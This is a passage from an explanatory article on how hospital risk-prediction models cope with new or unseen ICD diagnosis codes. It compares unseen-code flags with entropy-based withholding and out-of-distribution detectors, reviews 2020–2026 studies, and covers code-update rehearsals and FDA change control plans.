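
In the last row, withholding flagged predictions still lowers the error rate to 10%, but only 200 patients get a prediction. A hospital that can review 500 cases would do as well by picking them at random as by using the flag. A model trained only on ICD-9 codes would have been in roughly this situation in October 2015, and the sensible response then is to switch the model off until someone has converted the codes.

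A count or a weighted share of unseen codes can still rank patients when the yes/no flag is on for nearly everyone. But after a complete change of code set, almost every patient's share would be close to 100%, so these measures wouldn't help much either.

### Can the model's own uncertainty replace the flag?

Many models already come with a measure of uncertainty, and a hospital could withhold the predictions that are most uncertain. The usual measure for a predicted risk p is its entropy:

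H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a risk of 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. For the patient with the ignored code, the prediction of 4.7% has an entropy of 0.27. The correct prediction of 26.9% would have had an entropy of 0.84. Dropping the code lowered the entropy, so a rule based on entropy would be less likely to send this patient to review.

Another common method is to train several models from different random starts and measure how much their predictions differ. This can reveal an unseen code if each model assigns the code a different random embedding, but not if the code is dropped, because then none of the models receives it.

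Entropy has a further problem when the outcome is rare. If almost all predicted risks are below 50%, the patients with the highest entropy are those with the highest risk. A hospital that withheld high-entropy predictions of death as "uncertain" would then withhold its most serious warnings. Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *BEDS-Bench* that when few patients have the outcome, a high-entropy prediction can reasonably count as a confident positive one.

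### Tests of unfamiliar-patient detectors, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tested whether software could detect patients unlike those in the training data. They measured this with detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher novelty or uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. The inputs were 588 statistics computed from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and included no diagnosis codes. In each test they removed one group of patients from the training data, such as those with epilepsy, thyroid disorders or kidney failure, and then checked whether the model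 was less certain about that group.

In tests by Ulmer and colleagues, the uncertainty methods reliably recognized only one patient group missing from the training data, newborns in MIMIC-III, who differ from adults in nearly every measurement. Multiplying one measurement by up to 10,000, to imitate a data error, made most of the models more certain. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a neural network divides the space of possible inputs into regions that may extend without limit, so it can be very confident about a patient unlike any in the training data. Two simpler methods that estimate how typical a patient's data are did better on the corrupted measurements, but they also failed on most patient groups.

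Avati and colleagues used inputs closer to those of a typical coded model. Six of their seven models had a column for each code that could appear in the training data. They trained the models on one group of patients from MIMIC-III or a Chinese children's hospital and tested them on other groups. When they trained on newborns and tested on adults, the detection AUROC ranged from 0.000 to 1.000 across the models. A neural network scored 0.000 because it was more certain about practically every adult than about any newborn, yet its AUROC for predicting adult deaths was only 0.440.

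*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results from tests of six methods on intensive-care data from Amsterdam. Each method learns what typical training patients look like. Three methods detected COVID-19 patients, who were absent from training, with AUROCs above 0.70. A fourth, a normalizing flow network that estimates the probability of each combination of measurements, scored above 0.90. It also detected patients on drugs that support blood pressure or the heart, with AUROCs up to about 0.98.

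*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) reports the largest of these comparisons. It covers 7 methods of the same general kind and 17 that use the output or internal values of a trained prediction model. The table gives the best detection AUROC among all these methods.

| Unfamiliar patients | Trained on eICU | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 1.000 | 0.998 |
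| Patients first admitted to a different type of unit | – | 0.797 |
| Patients of a different ethnicity | 0.611 | – |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 0.517 | 0.570 |

These results come from the best of many methods, so they overstate the performance a hospital could expect from a method chosen in advance. One popular method, which relies on the model's highest predicted probability, had an AUROC of only 0.134 for recognizing eICU patients when used with a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV. With a transformer, a more complex type of network, its AUROC was 0.661.

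Newer detectors may do better, but any detector that uses only measurements would miss a code replacement. When the code for dilated cardiomyopathy changes on October 1, the change doesn't affect a patient's heart rate or blood pressure.

### A 2026 test of withholding uncertain predictions

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested the whole procedure, from measuring uncertainty to withholding predictions, in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*. They used models that predicted which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient had, based on vital signs and other measurements over time, a chest X-ray, or both. They withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, recalculated the AUROC on the rest, and averaged the result over many thresholds.

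| Model | AUROC, all predictions | Average AUROC, uncertain ones withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| Both (MedFuse) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, rare conditions weighted more heavily | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Withholding uncertain predictions lowered the AUROC of every standard model, when it should have raised it. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reversed this for MedFuse, so that withholding raised its average AUROC, but it more than doubled the overall calibration error. Lechuga López and colleagues report that the gains across their models were small on average, varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant.

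They attribute the failure to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. MedFuse's calibration error was 2.1 percentage points overall, but 49.2 for patients with the condition and 8.9 for those without it. However, a perfectly calibrated model can also show a large gap among patients with the condition. If it gives 100 patients a 10% risk, ten of them should have the condition. Among those ten, the predicted risk is 10% and the observed rate is 100%, a gap of 90 points. Among the other ninety, the gap is 10 points.

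A simpler explanation for the fall in AUROC may be that withholding predictions removed the patients who were easiest to rank. This can happen even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 40% risk, 400 a 10% risk and 500 a 2% risk. Its AUROC is 0.79. The 100 patients at 40% have the highest entropy, so the hospital withholds their predictions. Among the other 900, the AUROC is only 0.69. With a cutoff at 50%, the share of wrong yes-or-no answers also falls, from 9.0% to 5.6%.

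A hospital that withholds uncertain predictions to get better rankings may get worse ones. The study also drew its test patients from the same database as its training patients, so it did not include the added difficulty of unfamiliar patients or new codes.

### Which flagged patients need a review

An unseen-code flag has none of these estimation problems because it comes from a simple lookup, but the lookup doesn't show whether the code matters. Fisch and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy.

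In *BEDS-Bench*, models trained on men did no better than chance at flagging women as unfamiliar (detection AUROCs of 0.492 to 0.498), yet they predicted women's deaths about as well as men's. Avati and colleagues argue that there is no reason for a model to be less certain about patients for whom it works equally well. A logistic regression trained on adults had a higher AUROC on newborns (0.935) than on adults (0.706), so withholding every newborn's prediction would have discarded useful rankings.

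The hospital can avoid reviewing harmless codes by estimating how much each unseen code might change the decision. It runs the model twice, once without the code and once using the weight of a parent or neighboring code from the training data. In the readmission example, using a neighboring code's weight of 2.0 raises the prediction from 4.7% to 26.9%, past the 10% threshold for a phone call, so a clinician should look at the case. With a weight of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 5.2%, and the nurses' decision doesn't change.

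This check, like using the description alone, will miss a dangerous code whose neighbors are harmless. The hospital can reduce that risk by having a clinician read the list of new codes once a year and mark the dangerous ones for automatic review. This is manageable because the list has a few hundred codes, most of them irrelevant to the model's patients.

Detectors that look for unusual measurements can catch cases that the flag misses. The first COVID-19 patients had familiar codes, so a vocabulary check would not have flagged them, but the Amsterdam results suggest that a detector could have identified them from their measurements.

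### Storing the vocabulary and logging unseen codes

None of these studies documents a hospital that uses unseen-code flags in routine care, though some hospitals may use them without publishing the results. A hospital that wants to start has no published example to follow, but it can build a procedure from what developers know about codes and models.

The first requirement is to store the vocabulary with the model, as part of the same version. The stored file should contain:

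- every code the model can represent, in the exact format it expects
- the number of training patients with each code
- the year of the official code list and the edition of any grouping table.

Without this file, a hospital that replaces its model may keep checking codes against the old model's list. The patient counts matter after retraining because a code with three patients in the new training data is no longer unseen, so a simple flag would switch off even though the model has learned almost nothing about the code. The hospital can keep the flag on until the code has, say, 50 training patients, and label rare codes separately from unseen ones.

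The hospital should then log the unseen codes for every prediction and calculate the share of patients affected, by ward and by patient group. Suppose 1% of a hospital's 1,000 monthly admissions, or ten patients, normally have an unseen code. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 300, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If a code replacement affects eight patients on a cardiology ward in one month, the hospital's total rises to only about 18 and triggers no alarm. But the ward has 50 admissions a month and would normally have only one such patient every two months.

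Small wards need a different threshold. At the normal rate of 1%, a ward with 50 admissions a month has at least one affected patient in about 40% of months. One patient is 2% of the ward's admissions, so an alarm set at "2% or more" would go off in each of those months. The hospital can instead require several affected patients or combine a few months of data.

A log of familiar codes that have disappeared is just as important. In the transfer from Utah to Intermountain, the models lost much of their accuracy because they relied on codes that Intermountain never used. If a code with a large weight drops from 100 patients a month to none, the hospital should find out which code replaced it, whether or not the new code is in the vocabulary.

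### Rehearsing a code update

CMS publishes each year's new diagnosis codes before they take effect in October, so a hospital can test their effect on last year's patients:

1. List the deleted codes that are in the model's vocabulary and find their official replacements.
2. Copy last year's admissions and substitute the new codes for the old ones.
3. Run the unchanged model on both versions and compare each patient's two predictions.
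4. Add a mapping, for example from I42.00, I42.01 and I42.09 to the old column for I42.0, and run the model again.
5. Switch the mapping on for the same discharges that will have the new codes.

Step 3 shows the harm of doing nothing, and step 4 should restore the original predictions exactly. If it doesn't, the conversion has an error, such as a missing dot in the codes. The hospital doesn't need to know which patients had the familial form of the disease, because the mapping sends all three codes to the same column.

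The rehearsal covers only new codes that replace deleted ones. It can't show the effect of a code split off from a broader one that remains valid, or of a code for a new disease. It also assumes that coders will use the new codes as the official tables imply, which they may not do in the first few months.

### When to remap and when to retrain

The number of decisions that unseen codes change is a better basis for deciding when to act than the unseen rate alone. Suppose a hospital has 12,000 admissions a year. A set of new eye codes affects 3% of them, or 360 patients, but the rehearsal shows that no patient crosses the 10% threshold for a phone call. The split of the dilated cardiomyopathy code affects only 1%, or 120 patients, but 60 of them drop below the threshold and would miss their call. The cardiomyopathy change is therefore urgent, while the eye codes can wait.

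Remapping takes little time, so a hospital should do it before the update whenever a new code has a clear predecessor. Retraining takes longer, mostly because the hospital must wait for outcomes. In the earlier example, measuring the model's error reliably required roughly 100 affected patients. At 120 such patients a year, collecting 100 takes about ten months, and the last readmissions take another month to occur. Until the hospital retrains it, the remapped model treats all forms of the disease alike, as it did before the split.

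A new disease has no earlier code to map to and no past outcomes to learn from. Selective prediction, in which the hospital withholds the prediction and relies on clinicians, makes the most sense for these patients. The note shown to clinicians should distinguish them from patients with a remapped code, because "Scored as I42.0" describes a minor approximation, while "no similar code in the training data" is a reason to disregard the risk estimate.

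### Data shift as an early warning

Changes in the data can appear before outcomes are known, so detecting them could give early warning of falling accuracy. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested this idea on 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions from 2008 to 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. The inputs were basic patient characteristics and ICD codes, with the codes merged into broad chapters common to ICD-9 and ICD-10.

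One study first measured how much the distribution of inputs differed between each pair of years, without training a prediction model. It also trained models on each year's data to predict death and tested every model on all 12 years. In both analyses, the years fell into two groups, before and after the switch to ICD-10. For random forests, the groups were 2008–2014 and 2015–2019 based on inputs, and 2008–2013 and 2014–2019 based on recall, the share of deaths the models identified. Models generally did better on years from their own group.

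An unseen-code flag would have missed this shift because almost every chapter was familiar after the merging. The shift was in how often coders used each chapter. Cardiovascular procedures became less common in the records and imaging became more common, probably because ICD-10 assigns some procedures to different chapters. A hospital should therefore track the frequency of familiar codes as well as the rate of unseen ones.

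The evidence that the shift works as an early warning is weaker. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found a statistically significant match between the two groupings, with P values of 0.02 or 0.03 for nearly every measure. But their test treats the 12 years as independent even though neighboring years resemble each other, so any two quantities that each changed once near the middle of the period would pass it. The researchers also knew each admission's year only to within about one year, and they acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper than it was.

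The study also analyzed all the years in retrospect, so it doesn't show how many months of warning or how many false alarms a hospital would have had. The paper cites work by Peracchio and by Nicora on detecting such changes while a model is in use. For a scheduled code update, the published list of new codes gives a hospital more direct warning.

### FDA rules on planned changes

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prediction software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Significant changes to an authorized device usually require a new submission, which would be slow and expensive for a yearly code update. A 2022 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, lets a manufacturer instead get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

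The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It is nonbinding and replaces a version from December 2024. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, it covers what a plan must contain, how the agency reviews it and when a change still needs a new submission. A plan has three parts:

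- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Under the FDA's December 2024 version, manufacturers should state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, an observed drift in the data, or a fixed schedule. They should keep the test data separate from the retraining data and set the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a change fails those criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change does not go ahead. The plan should also explain how users will learn about each update.

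A yearly code update seems well suited to such a plan. The FDA asks for changes that are specific and testable, and it lists changes to a device's inputs among the suitable types. A manufacturer could propose to map each new diagnosis code to its closest familiar parent every October. It would release the update only if predictions for unaffected patients stayed the same and the rehearsal restored the predictions for patients with replaced codes. However, the six example scenarios in the 2024 version concern patient monitors, ventilators and medical images, so manufacturers have no example plan for a code update.

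A new disease is harder to plan for. If the plan doesn't cover adding it to the model, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer will probably need to make a new submission if the change is significant. Including the unseen-code flag in the plan from the start would let the hospital identify patients with the new disease in the meantime.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers found all four elements they looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users, in 72% of those plans.

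According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has relaxed oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently, so some hospital models may face lighter rules. A visible flag would be useful in these tools too, because clinicians can't properly review a risk estimate if they don't know that the model ignored one of the patient's diagnoses. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft, but it is on an agency agenda of documents to be finalized.
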